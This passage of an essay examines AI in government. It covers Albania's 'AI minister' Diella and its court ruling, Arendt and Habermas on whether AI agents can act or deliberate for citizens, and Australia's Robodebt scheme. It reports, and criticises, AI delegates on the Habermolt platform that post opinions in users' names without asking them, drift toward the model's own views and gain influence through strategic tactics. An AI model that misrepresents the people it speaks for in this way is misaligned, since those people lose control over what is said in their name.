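Little public information exists about what Diella does in procurement. A month after the announcement, DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) found that Diella was still a smiling avatar giving simple answers on e-Albania. The government's page describes Diella's mission as wider access to public services, digital records and more use of AI in important sectors, and does not mention awarding contracts. The Constitutional Court later described Diella as a tool for processing tender data faster and preventing unlawful conduct. That description would fit either a program that flags suspicious bids for an official to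 investigate or one that ranks bids and whose ranking officials always accept. None of these accounts names a contract that Diella awarded.

The National Agency for Information Society, which runs e-Albania, built Diella. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up* reports corruption investigations involving Diella's creators. In December 2025 the agency's director and her deputy were placed under house arrest while anti-corruption prosecutors investigated them over rigged tenders. Whether or not they are guilty, the case exposes a gap in Rama's promise, because software can take a bribable official out of a tender only if the people who build and configure it are honest.

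### What the Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the passages about Diella. They argued that the President had invented a new ministerial structure and given the Prime Minister responsibilities found in neither the constitution nor the law. They also said Diella did not meet the constitutional requirements for a minister. The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its full reasons on 9 November.

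The court's October statement, which Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026) prints in full, considers three powers under which it might have heard the case:

- The court can review general rules. But the passages about Diella concerned one person, the Prime Minister, and did not by themselves create any new powers or bodies.
- It can settle disputes between state bodies over their powers. But the deputies were not a party to any such dispute, and nobody had infringed a power of theirs.
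- It can check whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office. But whatever the decrees called Diella, it held no such office.

The court therefore never examined the merits, as 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën", Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports. It found that no AI system had been appointed to office, so its ruling did not uphold such an appointment. TV Klan (2026) wrongly reported that Diella's appointment remained in force. The decrees do remain in force, but they only assign a responsibility to Rama. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* correctly noted that the ruling did not confirm that the appointment was constitutional.

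*Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the judges as calling Diella a program that is not a natural person, has no rights of its own and lacks the capacity to act independently. They also held that it was not a ministry, since it had no organisation, property or legal responsibility of its own. "Capacity to act independently" is meant here in the legal sense, in which a child lacks the capacity to sign a contract, and does not describe how much of the work the program does unsupervised.

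The court also held, in general remarks about AI in government, that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. Responsibility stays with the body or official that the law gives the power to, and officials may not use technology as an excuse to avoid it. According to Radio Nacional, the court also wants a clear legal basis for such systems, human supervision, protection against bias, and a way to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data. KShH and SCiDEV (2025), a human rights group and a research centre, had warned the previous December that the Albanian state's use of AI was growing without a complete legal framework to protect rights and ensure accountability.

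The rule about public powers applies the authority argument to software, so an official cannot transfer her power by installing a program. But the rule does not rule out nominal review. A procurement officer who signs every award the system recommends must answer for each one, and the court did not settle how much she has to do for the decision to be hers in substance. The court had already found that it could not hear the case, so its remarks have not yet been tested on a real tender.

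One judge agreed with the result but not the reasoning. The judge thought the request failed as soon as the court found that the passages were not general rules. The deputies had not asked for a ruling on disputes between state bodies or on eligibility for office, and although a court may choose which law applies, it may not change what the parties have asked for. The judge worried that if someone raised those questions later, the court might treat them as already decided.

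Two others, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They would have examined the merits and struck the passages down. In their opinion, a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions, so an AI system cannot do the job. They also rejected the idea that calling Diella a minister was just a matter of image, because the law regulates the composition of the Council of Ministers.

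The dissenters' objection would apply however well Diella chose between bidders, because even a program that never chose wrongly could not resign or go to prison. The majority did not dispute this. It held that Diella was not a minister, so the question of its eligibility did not arise, while the dissenters thought the decrees were unlawful precisely because they presented Diella as a minister. Nothing in the reported opinions supports the view that an AI system may hold ministerial office.

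### Labour, work and action

*The Human Condition* (1958) sets out Arendt's account of action and divides the active life into labour, work and action. Labour, such as cooking, meets the needs of the body and is never finished, because people use up what it produces. Work makes things that last, such as a table or a bridge. The maker starts with a plan and is done when the thing exists. Action is what people do directly with one another through speech and deeds, as when workers start a strike or a group of colonies declares independence.

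Action depends on what Arendt called plurality, the fact that many different people live in the world, rather than copies of one person. People need to speak because they differ, and they are alike enough to understand one another. Acting also means beginning something that nobody could have predicted. Arendt traced this capacity to birth, since each newborn is a new beginning. Other people respond to an action in their own ways, so no one controls where it leads.

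She also thought that action reveals *who* a person is, as opposed to *what* they are. What a person is includes their talents, faults and qualifications, which somebody else might share. A person reveals who they are through what they say and do among other people, who often see it more clearly than the person does.

From this Arendt drew a conclusion about delegation. A slaveholder makes others labour for him, and an idle heir enjoys a world of objects to which he has added nothing. Their lives may be unjust, she wrote, but they are human lives. A life without speech and action, in her view, has stopped being one. This is a constitutive argument:

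1. Action reveals who the actor is and begins something that is her own.
2. When a substitute acts, the action reveals the substitute and begins something of his.
3. So a person who leaves it to a substitute has not acted.

Suppose a mother plans to speak against closing the village school but sends her brother to the meeting instead. He may speak better than she would have and win the vote. But the council meets him rather than her, and when someone raises a point that neither sibling had foreseen, he decides how to answer.

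The argument is weaker when the substitute has a mandate. If nurses vote to strike and their union's negotiator delivers the notice, most people would say that the nurses have acted. Arendt could reply that they acted when they met and voted, and that the negotiator only carried out their decision. This seems a fair answer, but it narrows the argument. The argument then rules out letting someone else decide, but still permits a good deal of speaking on others' behalf.

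### Judgement and opinion

Arendt thought political judgement also had to be a person's own, although it relies on considering other people's positions. In her essay "Truth and Politics" (1967), she described forming an opinion by imagining how a matter looks from the positions of people who are absent. Kant had called this an enlarged mentality, and it differs from feeling what those people feel or counting how many of them are on each side. In lectures in the 1960s, Arendt gave the example of looking at a slum dwelling and imagining how she would feel if she had to live there. The residents might have got used to it, so her judgement need not match theirs. She died before writing her planned book on judging, and her scattered remarks on the subject don't add up to a full theory.

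In *On Revolution* (1963), Arendt applied this view of opinion to representative government. She wrote that voters can have their interests represented but "neither their actions nor their opinions". Interests can be identified without public discussion. An agronomist, for example, can establish that a valley's farmers need irrigation without asking what each of them thinks. But people form opinions by arguing with one another in public. Until they do, they have only moods, and a representative has no opinions of theirs to convey.

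Like Rousseau, Arendt believed that citizens lose something essential when they only elect people to govern them. But she disliked his idea of the general will because it gives a people a single will, and she thought politics needed many opinions. She admired the councils that arose in several revolutions, including Hungary's in 1956, where people debated in small local bodies that sent deputies to higher ones. The deputies were free to form new opinions among themselves. Arendt accepted that citizens who did not care to take part would be governed by those who did.

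Her claim seems right about opinions that people have not yet formed, but too strong about those they have already formed. Suppose the tenants of a housing block meet, argue for an evening and agree that they would rather have a new roof than lower rents. Their delegate can report this opinion accurately to the landlord, but she cannot revise it for them. If the landlord reveals that the building will be demolished in five years, the tenants will have to meet again, because nobody can know what they would conclude from news they have not discussed. This matters a great deal for AI systems meant to speak for citizens, but less for Diella, which nobody proposed as a representative of anyone's opinions.

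### Is awarding a contract politics?

Arendt's argument about action counts against Diella only if awarding a contract is an action in her sense. She would probably have called it administration. In *On Revolution* she wrote that the councils' fatal mistake had been to confuse taking part in public affairs with managing things in the public interest, as when workers' councils tried to run factories. At a conference in Toronto in 1972, she said that whatever can be figured out belongs to administration, and that public debate about it is phoney. Asked for an example, she said there was no need to debate that everyone should have adequate housing, but that whether housing should be racially integrated was a political question.

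By this standard, much of procurement is not political. When a town invites bids to supply its school meals, somebody can figure out whether a company has a food hygiene certificate and whether its prices add up. Two procurement officers who apply the same published criteria to the same bids ought to pick the same winner, so it should not matter which of them decides. If the award revealed who the officer was, that would be grounds for an investigation. Arendt's account of action therefore gives no reason to keep software from doing this job.

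It does give a reason to keep people in charge of the criteria. The town has to decide whether to pay more for food from local farms and whether a firm that underpays its drivers may bid. These choices resemble Arendt's question about integrated housing. If a program settles them by how it scores bids, the townspeople and their councillors miss a chance to argue about them, and may not know they have missed it.

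Diella's speech to parliament came closer to action in Arendt's sense than anything it is known to do with tenders. Arendt expected speakers in a place like parliament to show who they are, but the deputies saw a face and heard a voice without learning whose words they were. If Rama's staff wrote the speech, Rama could have delivered it himself and taken questions.

Arendt's distinction between politics and administration has many critics. Jürgen Habermas, in "Hannah Arendt's Communications Concept of Power" (1977), thought a modern state could not maintain it. Governments spend most of their time on economic and social questions, so excluding these would leave little to politics. Even an administrative decision such as a road contract may determine which villages can get their crops to market. Habermas also objected that Arendt separated opinion from knowledge so sharply that she left no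 room for settling practical questions by argument. His own account of legitimacy, covered in the next section, depends on people being able to do so.

The political theorist and Arendt scholar Hanna Pitkin asked in "Justice: On Relating Private and Public" (1981) what citizens would talk about if they had to leave their material needs at home. She proposed that any issue can become political, depending on how people take it up. People enter public life wanting something for themselves. To get it, they have to turn "I want" into "I am entitled to", a claim that others can test against shared standards. Pitkin's *The Attack of the Blob* (1998) adds that Arendt wrote about "the social", her name for the spread of household and economic concerns into public life, as though it were a monster from outer space swallowing people. This was strange for a thinker who insisted that people can always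 act.

Pitkin's proposal fits procurement better than Arendt's division does. Comparing school-meal bids is routine until a losing company claims that the criteria favoured the mayor's cousin. The comparison then becomes a matter of justice, and people will want to argue about it. But if any decision can become political in this way, we cannot use Arendt's argument to identify in advance which decisions people must make for themselves. That is a problem for anyone who wants to base on it a fixed list of decisions that AI agents may never take, such as the "non-delegable core" discussed in a later section.

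### Nobody to answer

Arendt's other objection does not depend on the distinction between politics and administration. In *The Human Condition* she called bureaucracy "rule by nobody" and warned that it can be one of the cruellest forms of rule. She explained why in *On Violence* (1970). A tyrant is traditionally a ruler who does not have to account for what he does, but in a fully developed bureaucracy, where each office applies rules made in another, nobody could account for what is done. Citizens therefore have nobody to argue with, take grievances to or put pressure on.

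Arendt was writing about offices full of people, so her complaint is not about machines as such. If a clerk says the decision came from another department, and that department says it only followed the guidelines, nobody takes responsibility for the decision. Software can make responsibility easier to avoid, since there may be no clerk who ever looked at the file.

Suppose a program scores bids for a road-repair contract, and Mira's small firm loses by 71 points to 74. She asks the procurement officer why. If the officer can show her how the firm got its score, listen when Mira says that the program misread her safety record, and correct the award if she is right, then somebody has answered her, and it hardly matters that a program did the arithmetic. If the officer can only repeat that the program gave the firm 71, this is rule by nobody, even though the officer signed the letter.

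The Albanian court's rule on responsibility is meant to prevent this, and Arendt would have sympathised with it. In "Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship" (1964), she considered defendants who say they were only cogs in a machine. Because a court tries persons and not systems, she observed, it asks such a defendant why he became a cog or went on being one. An Albanian official who blames Diella for a crooked award should be asked much the same question. But Arendt's defendants knew what they were doing, whereas an official who has only ever seen a score may have no idea that anything is wrong. Holding that official responsible afterwards gives Mira someone to punish, but Mira still had nobody who could have heard her out in time.

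If the program decided exactly as well as an honest officer, it would remove the worry that officials who never have to explain themselves grow careless. But Mira may be owed an explanation even when the award is right. This part of the objection, the owed-decision argument, survives but is not very strong here. Nobody has a right to a road contract, and a clear written account of the scores, with a person who can reopen the award, would probably give her all she can fairly ask for. The claim to an explanation is much more serious when the state is taking someone's benefits or liberty.

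Taxpayers also have a claim, because the money is theirs. Arendt's argument is stronger for them, since they cannot appeal against individual contract awards and depend on someone being answerable for the whole system.

Rama could reply, with some force, that Albania has had plenty of corruption under answerable officials. An official who steers contracts to his friends answers to nobody either, unless a prosecutor catches him, and a program that applied published criteria to every bid might leave the public better informed about state spending. But a prosecutor can at least seize an official's emails and question his colleagues. If someone had altered Diella to favour one company, investigators would need to know who could change the program, when they had changed it and what it had recommended before and after. A government would have to keep those records and let outsiders see them to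 show that nobody was rigging tenders.

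## AI representatives that deliberate for citizens, and Habermas's account of legitimacy

Arendt's claim that nobody can represent opinions people have not yet formed bears on AI agents built to learn a citizen's views and then join political discussions for her. In 2019 César Hidalgo suggested giving every citizen a "digital twin", a software model of her views that would take part in politics on her behalf. Language models have since made the idea practical enough to test.

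The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who died in March 2026 (NPR, *Acclaimed 20th century philosopher Jürgen Habermas dies at 96*, 2026), developed a theory of legitimacy that explains why citizens might have to take part in deliberation themselves. Two of the best-known AI systems for political discussion are named after him.

### From mediating to standing in

The earlier of the two is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024. It mediates between people who still speak for themselves. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (Lazar and Cuéllar, 2025) reprints its procedure. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question. A language model drafts statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them so that the system can select the most promising. The members then rank the statements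 and write criticisms of the winner. The system revises the winning statement in response, and the members rank the new versions and choose between the old winner and the new one. A round takes about fifteen minutes.

According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those by human mediators, and the machine produced them in seconds rather than minutes. An obituary of Habermas in the Bulgarian outlet Banker reports that in 2025 he objected to Google's use of his name and doubted that people could delegate the resolution of their conflicts to a machine.

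The Habermas Machine predicts people's preferences, but only to choose which drafts to show them. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents take part in discussions in people's place. A new user's agent interviews her and saves what it learns in a text file that serves as its memory. She sets how often it looks for new discussions. When it finds one and judges that it knows enough about it, it writes an opinion in her name without asking her. She can also send it to a particular discussion, and it then interviews her about the topic first.

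Agents may also propose statements for everyone to agree on, and each agent ranks all the proposals. The platform combines the rankings by the Schulze method, which compares every pair of statements by counting how many agents prefer each. A statement that beats all the others wins. If the results form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the winner is the statement with the strongest chain of victories.

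A discussion has no fixed end, and new statements can arrive at any time. The platform places each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next review it. Before that review, a user's ranking includes a statement that neither she nor her agent has considered.

Users can change anything their agents have written, and the platform then recalculates the result. Once a week it emails each user about the action by her agent that a language model selects as most likely to misrepresent her. When Low and colleagues reported their results in May 2026, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

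### How well the agents spoke for their users

Low and colleagues tested whether agents were expressing their users' views or falling back on what the language model would say anyway. They measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Opinions that agents wrote unprompted averaged 0.745, while those that followed an interview on the topic were more varied, averaging 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions began with "Technical safety governance is", although almost all the agents had a substantial memory of their users to draw on.

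Giving agents more information did not seem to help, since those with longer memories wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like everyone else's. Agents that users ran on their own systems presumably used a wider range of models, but their opinions were just as similar (0.747), which suggests that the problem does not come from a single model.

This is good evidence that something made the opinions more alike, but weaker evidence of how far they misrepresented anyone. Only 33 opinions followed an interview on the topic, and people willing to be interviewed may already hold more distinctive views. The measure also compares the opinions with one another, not with what the users believed. Fifty-four users who agreed about technical safety governance would want their agents to give similar opinions, though probably not as similar as these were.

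Other evidence is mixed. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Gudiño and colleagues in which language models predicted people's policy choices more accurately than those people's political orientation did. It also cites work by Taubenfeld and colleagues, who gave agents distinct political positions and found that the agents drifted towards the model's own views as a debate went on. The same agent might correctly predict that its user opposes a new airport and still give way too easily when another agent argues for one.

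It is also hard to judge whether a collective statement represents the people behind it. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing such statements. They asked two language models to judge, for each agent, whether a statement represented that agent's user better than a simple baseline. Habermolt's own method did well with both judges. But when the researchers told a model to write a single specific statement, one judge rated it above the baseline in 26% of clear verdicts and the other in 87%. Because the judges disagreed so much, neither can replace asking the users.

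Users do have a say, in a sense, because they can correct their agents. But of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only eight had revised one. It seems more likely that many of the other 83 never looked than that they were all satisfied. If so, their control over what the agents said was nominal. A correction also changes only what an agent says in future. If the agent has already misstated its user's view of immigration in twelve discussions, she has to find and correct all twelve.

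### What people thought of having an agent speak for them

Anthis and colleagues ran a more controlled test in which 746 Americans each tried three ways of dividing a budget between four priorities in AI safety policy. On privacy, for example, the priorities included limiting government surveillance and requiring consent for the use of personal data. In one version, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other citizens. In another, an agent interviewed her and then took her place. In the third, a single AI system interviewed her and set the budget by itself.

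On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated speaking for themselves 7.6 on average, having an agent speak for them 6.9, and the single system 6.1. The researchers emphasise that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct discussion, but that figure comes from a longer questionnaire. On the 1-to-10 scale, the agents closed only a little over half of the gap. Fairness ratings did not differ significantly between speaking through an agent and speaking in person.

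Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them correctly, and these judgements explained almost none of the preference for speaking in person. So the preference did not seem to come from a belief that the agents had got them wrong. One participant wrote that "it felt like I had no agency in the discussion despite the short interview".

This resembles the equal-quality question, and it suggests that many people still value taking part themselves even when the delegate does well. It does not show that this value matters morally, since some participants may simply have enjoyed talking. The other discussants were also AI personas, so nobody in the experiment gave up a conversation with a fellow citizen. Participants split evenly when asked to compare an agent with a discussion among humans, which none of them had tried.

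### Habermas on reasons and legitimate law

Habermas's answer to why it matters who speaks begins with the distinction between strategic and communicative action in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). In strategic action, a person tries to get others to do what she wants, for instance by threatening or misleading them. In communicative action, people try to reach an understanding, and each goes along only because of reasons she accepts. A landlord who tells a tenant to pay more or leave is acting strategically. A landlord who explains why the rent has to rise, and would drop the increase if the tenant showed that his calculations were wrong, is acting communicatively.

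Someone who speaks in this second way makes what Habermas called validity claims. She claims that what she says is true, that it is right for her to say it in this situation, and that she means it. The hearer can reject any of these. Habermas imagined a professor who asks a student to fetch a glass of water. The student might reply that the nearest tap is too far away, that he is not the professor's servant, or that the professor only wants to embarrass him. By making the request, the professor takes on an obligation to answer such objections, and the student takes on an obligation of his own if he accepts the request.

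*Between Facts and Norms* (1992) applies this account to law. Its discourse principle holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as participants in a rational discussion. In such a discussion, everyone may speak and question any claim, and the only pressure to agree comes from what Habermas called the "unforced force of the better argument". Legitimate law therefore needs procedures that let citizens take part in making it, and rights that protect them when they do.

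Habermas had already criticised technocracy in the 1960s, when he argued that experts were treating practical questions as technical ones. An engineer can calculate how much traffic a street will carry, but not whether a town should prefer quiet streets to quick journeys. That depends on how its residents want to live, and they may change their minds as they talk about it. Habermas thought engineers were still needed, but he wanted the public and its politicians to question them and to reconsider their own aims in light of the answers.

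Critics have often said that Habermas's ideal discussion ignores how power works in real discussions. He did recognise that the millions of citizens in a modern state cannot all deliberate together, and he described democratic politics as running on two tracks. On the first, people in newspapers, clubs, campaigns and ordinary conversation notice problems and argue about them, without deciding anything. On the second, parliaments deliberate under formal rules and make laws. The laws owe their legitimacy to both tracks, because the public's arguments must be able to reach the legislature and change what it does.

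### Does a simulated position count?

Habermas's theory suggests the following argument against AI delegates:

1. A law is legitimate only if it comes out of a discussion in which the people it binds can accept or reject the reasons for it.
2. Accepting or rejecting a reason means taking a position, which others can then ask one to defend.
3. An AI agent that simulates a citizen's response predicts her position, but she has not taken it.
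4. So the simulated position adds nothing to the law's legitimacy, however accurate it is.

This is a constitutive argument, and the discourse principle seems at first to undermine it, because it concerns what people *could* agree to. If hypothetical agreement is enough, an accurate simulation would be excellent evidence of it, perhaps better than a noisy public meeting.

Habermas rejected this reading in "Discourse Ethics" (1983), where he argued that people can justify a norm only by holding a real discussion, not by imagining one. His first reason was that taking part is a person's best protection against others who misdescribe her interests. His second was that her own description of her interests has to be open to other people's criticism, so what she wants may not be settled until they have talked.

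A perfect agent would remove the first of these reasons, since it would never misdescribe her. The second is harder to answer. Suppose a town is considering closing its high street to cars. Owen, who owns a hardware shop on the street, has told his agent that his customers need to park outside. At a public meeting, a neighbour in a wheelchair might explain that parked vans force her into the road, and Owen might decide that a few loading bays would be enough. A good enough agent could hear the same argument from the neighbour's agent, predict that Owen would change his mind, and accept the loading bays on his behalf.

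Owen himself would still be against the closure. If the council told him that he had agreed to it, he could fairly reply that nobody had convinced him of anything. He would not have heard the argument that supposedly changed his mind, so he could not accept it, dispute it or explain it to his customers. This objection holds even if the agent's prediction was perfect.

Jarrett and colleagues, whose work Low and colleagues discuss, define a faithful digital representative as one that leads the group to the same outcome as the person would have. By that standard, Owen's agent represented him faithfully. The standard captures one thing people want from a representative, but it doesn't measure whether anyone has been persuaded, and Habermas thought persuasion gives the outcome its authority.

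The experiment by Anthis and colleagues offers a little evidence of this kind of change. Participants' own preferred budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points after they had spoken for themselves and 13.9 after an agent had spoken for them, a statistically significant but small difference. Some of the movement in both cases may be ordinary inconsistency, because people often give different answers when asked the same question twice. These participants also knew that a discussion was taking place and gave ratings during it, but a Habermolt user may not know that her agent has joined one. If she doesn't, the discussion can't change her mind unless she reads about it later.

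### Members of parliament and anonymous arguments

Most citizens take no position on most bills. Unlike Rousseau, Habermas accepted elected representatives, as long as parliament stays open to arguments from the public. So the argument's first premise cannot require every citizen to accept or reject the reasons for every law, because that would rule out parliaments as well as AI agents.

A weaker version of the premise would require that those who deliberate take positions of their own and that everyone else can challenge them. A member of parliament meets this requirement because she says what she herself thinks, has to defend it against her opponents, and may lose her seat over it. An agent on Habermolt instead claims to say what Owen thinks. People who find its opinion outrageous cannot vote it out, and it would be pointless to demand an explanation from Owen, who may never have seen the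 opinion.

Owen can fix this by reading the opinion, correcting it and endorsing it. He has then taken the position himself, just as he would still be the one apologizing if a friend helped him write the apology, or the one voting if a proxy cast his vote on his instructions. The argument therefore applies to agents that decide what to say for people, but only weakly to agents that help people say what they think.

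The argument is also hard to reconcile with another part of Habermas's theory. He wrote that popular sovereignty in a large society lies in "subjectless" communication rather than in any identifiable group of people. In such communication, arguments pass through so many conversations that nobody can say whose they are. An argument from an anonymous leaflet can improve a law as much as one from a famous campaigner. If so, it is not obvious why an argument from a language model should count for less.

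I think the best reply separates arguments from assent. Suppose Owen's agent points out that closing the high street would cut off the night bus that hospital cleaners take home. The councillors can check this, and if it is true, they have a reason to change the plan, regardless of who or what thought of it. The fourth step of the argument is therefore too strong, since an agent can contribute to a legitimate decision. But if ten thousand agents mention the night bus, the council has still learned only that one fact. It has not learned that ten thousand residents care about the bus, and it has not persuaded those residents of anything. The 36 opinions with the same opening words show how badly a head count could mislead.

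A council could therefore use agents to look for considerations it has missed, but it should not treat their rankings as public agreement. The opinions on Habermolt supply arguments that a council could consider, but the winning statement looks like a verdict from people who may not have heard of it.

Whether agents find good arguments when they debate one another is a further question. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions in which every citizen was simulated, and measured each one's influence by how close the group's final budget came to the budget that citizen wanted:

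100 − ½(|*p*<sub>1</sub> − *g*<sub>1</sub>| + |*p*<sub>2</sub> − *g*<sub>2</sub>| + |*p*<sub>3</sub> − *g*<sub>3</sub>| + |*p*<sub>4</sub> − *g*<sub>4</sub>|)

The *p* terms are the percentages the citizen wanted for the four priorities, and the *g* terms are the percentages the group chose. A citizen who wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 would score 80 if the group chose 25 for each.

Agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. They also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on one company's model rather than another's. Telling an agent to rely on structured logic rather than personal stories made no significant difference. This doesn't prove that good arguments had no effect, because an analytical style is not the same as a good argument. But a strategic speaker would exploit most of the factors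 that did matter. A campaign group that discovered them could tell its members to make their agents write at length and cooperate less, and 80% of the human participants were at least moderately worried about this kind of manipulation.

Agents can also agree too readily. When the researchers first asked them to write policies in ordinary language, every discussion ended at the earliest possible point because the agents already agreed. The researchers switched to budgets so that some disagreement would persist.

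### A say for people who would otherwise have none

Defenders of AI delegates can accept much of this and still think Habermas makes the wrong comparison. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* describes a tenants' committee deciding whether to approve a rent increase. Most tenants will not be there and will learn of the decision only when it is final. Without an agent, a nurse who works nights would usually have no say.

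This is a serious point, and it applies well beyond tenants' committees. The nurse has an interest in a lower rent whether or not she has deliberated about it. If her agent tells the committee that she cannot afford another £80 a month, and the committee listens, she is better off than if nobody had mentioned it. Lazar and Cuéllar are critical of automated democracy, but they also favour AI advocates for people and groups who lack the staff to press their own interests.

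But the committee may also behave differently because the agents are there. A landlord who can show that 200 agents took part has less reason to move the meeting to a time when the nurse can come. Low and colleagues themselves warn that agents could distort decisions while "creating the appearance of broad participation". The defence is therefore stronger where agents add to what people already do than where they give an institution an excuse to stop inviting people.

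Lazar and Cuéllar accept that democracy depends on delegation, but they think individuals should perform some democratic functions themselves. They think a person has reasons to take part that only she can fulfil, and that her fellow citizens have reasons to include her that they cannot fulfil by including a proxy. A minority may be well represented by agents who attend every meeting and still be excluded. The argument is an owed-decision argument as well as a constitutive one, because the minority has a claim to be heard by the people who have been ignoring it.

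They also object to treating democracy mainly as a way to find the position with the most support. Citizens have conflicting interests, and the losers need a procedure they can follow and challenge if they are to accept the result. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* similarly criticises engineers who favour efficient ways of adding up people's existing beliefs. Both criticisms recall Habermas's complaint about technocracy. The objection to opacity, however, would lose its force if someone built an agent whose reasoning ordinary people could check.

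In *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, an unpublished workshop draft, Pressly (2026) thinks an AI system could not be a proper partner in democratic discussion, even if it argued better than most people. Partners in self-government live under the laws they make and have equal standing to call one another to account. On this view, a chatbot has no such stake in the law, and its user can end the conversation whenever she has had enough.

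Pressly criticizes machines that talk to citizens, not machines that talk for them. The argument about standing is less damaging to machines that talk for citizens, because they represent people with a stake in the outcome. Owen has to live with the traffic scheme even if his agent does not, so the discussion includes someone affected by it, though only through his agent. Similarly, a lawyer may argue about a law that will never affect her.

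Pressly's other concern applies more easily to AI delegates. People who get used to patient, well-informed machines may lose patience with neighbours who ramble or refuse to see the point, and democracy requires them to put up with such neighbours. If delegates deliberated for them, they would not have to deal with these neighbours at all. The Carnegie Council's *An Ethical Grey Zone* (2024) raises the related worry that a discussion between digital twins does nothing to strengthen ties between the people they stand for. Researchers could test these predictions about habits by following people who use such agents for several years. Nobody yet knows how large the effect would be, or whether people who never went to meetings have much of this patience to lose.

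Less ambitiously, the nurse's agent could tell her that the committee will discuss the rent on Thursday, explain the landlord's figures, and help her write three sentences for the chair to read out. The committee would then know what one of its tenants thinks, and any answer from the landlord could reach her before the vote.

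## Automated debt notices: Robodebt and Pettit's account of domination

The nurse's agent could tell the tenants' committee about her finances before it voted. Australians who received debt notices under the Robodebt scheme could usually object only after the decision, and few could find out how the government had calculated what they owed. In the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, this lack of control is a wrong in itself. The theory applies to private AI agents as well as to governments.

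### How Robodebt worked

A Royal Commission reported on Robodebt in July 2023, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview. Australian benefits depend on how much a recipient earns each fortnight. Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared the earnings recipients had declared with those their employers had reported to the tax office. In about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year, an officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details.

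Robodebt kept the comparison but dropped most of the checking. It sent the recipient a letter with instructions to explain the difference online. If she did not respond, could not explain it or agreed with the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year. It then raised a debt for each fortnight in which this average was too high for the benefit she had received.

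Suppose Daniel earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. He reports this correctly, and receives a benefit of A$500 in each fortnight without work and nothing in the rest. His employer reports A$26,000 for the year, so the system treats him as earning A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights. The real benefit rules are complicated, but suppose each dollar above A$100 a fortnight reduces the payment by 50 cents. Someone earning A$1,000 would then be entitled to:

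500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50

On this calculation Daniel received A$450 too much in each of the 13 fortnights without work, or A$5,850 in total. The scheme's 10% penalty would bring the demand to A$6,435, although he owes nothing.

Averaging is harmless when someone earns the same amount every fortnight. But the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford pointed out in Austaxpolicy that many recipients do not work standard hours. Students' earnings also rarely follow the tax year. Whiteford's reaction when he noticed the problem in 2017 was "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter.

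Responding might not have helped Daniel. Some recipients confirmed a correct annual total on the screen, but nobody had warned them that the system would then average it. Others never saw the letter because it went to an old address. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with.

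The scheme also shifted the burden of proof from officers to recipients, who now had to show that they did not owe a debt. They might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. Officials left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters to push people online. From September 2016 they sent 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files that officers had previously reviewed in a year.

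Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law required actual fortnightly earnings. The proposal that went to cabinet omitted averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts based on averages alone, and the Federal Court declared that an average could not by itself establish a debt. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. According to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*, the inquiry found that the scheme had caused at least three known suicides. A court approved a further class action settlement in June 2026, and SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

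Automation explains Robodebt's scale more than its error. In 2015, staff ran a manual version of the scheme that also relied on employers' figures when recipients did not respond. A rule that only people may raise debts would have allowed the same error, though officials could hardly have made it 20,000 times a week.

### Can there be a decision if nobody made up their mind?

Someone who wants to challenge an automated notice, or to rely on a favourable one, may first have to show that it is a decision. Joseph Pintarich failed to do so. In 2014 he owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest, and asked it to waive the interest. An officer typed details into a template, and a computer system produced and sent a letter that the officer had not read. The letter said the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, including interest, by the end of January. Pintarich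 showed it to his bank, borrowed money and paid on time. The tax office later waived only a small part of the interest, and said it had never decided to waive the rest.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three Federal Court of Australia judges sided with the tax office. They agreed that the letter's natural meaning was that the payment would settle everything. But they held that a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision to waive it. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal, as The Tax Institute (2018) records.

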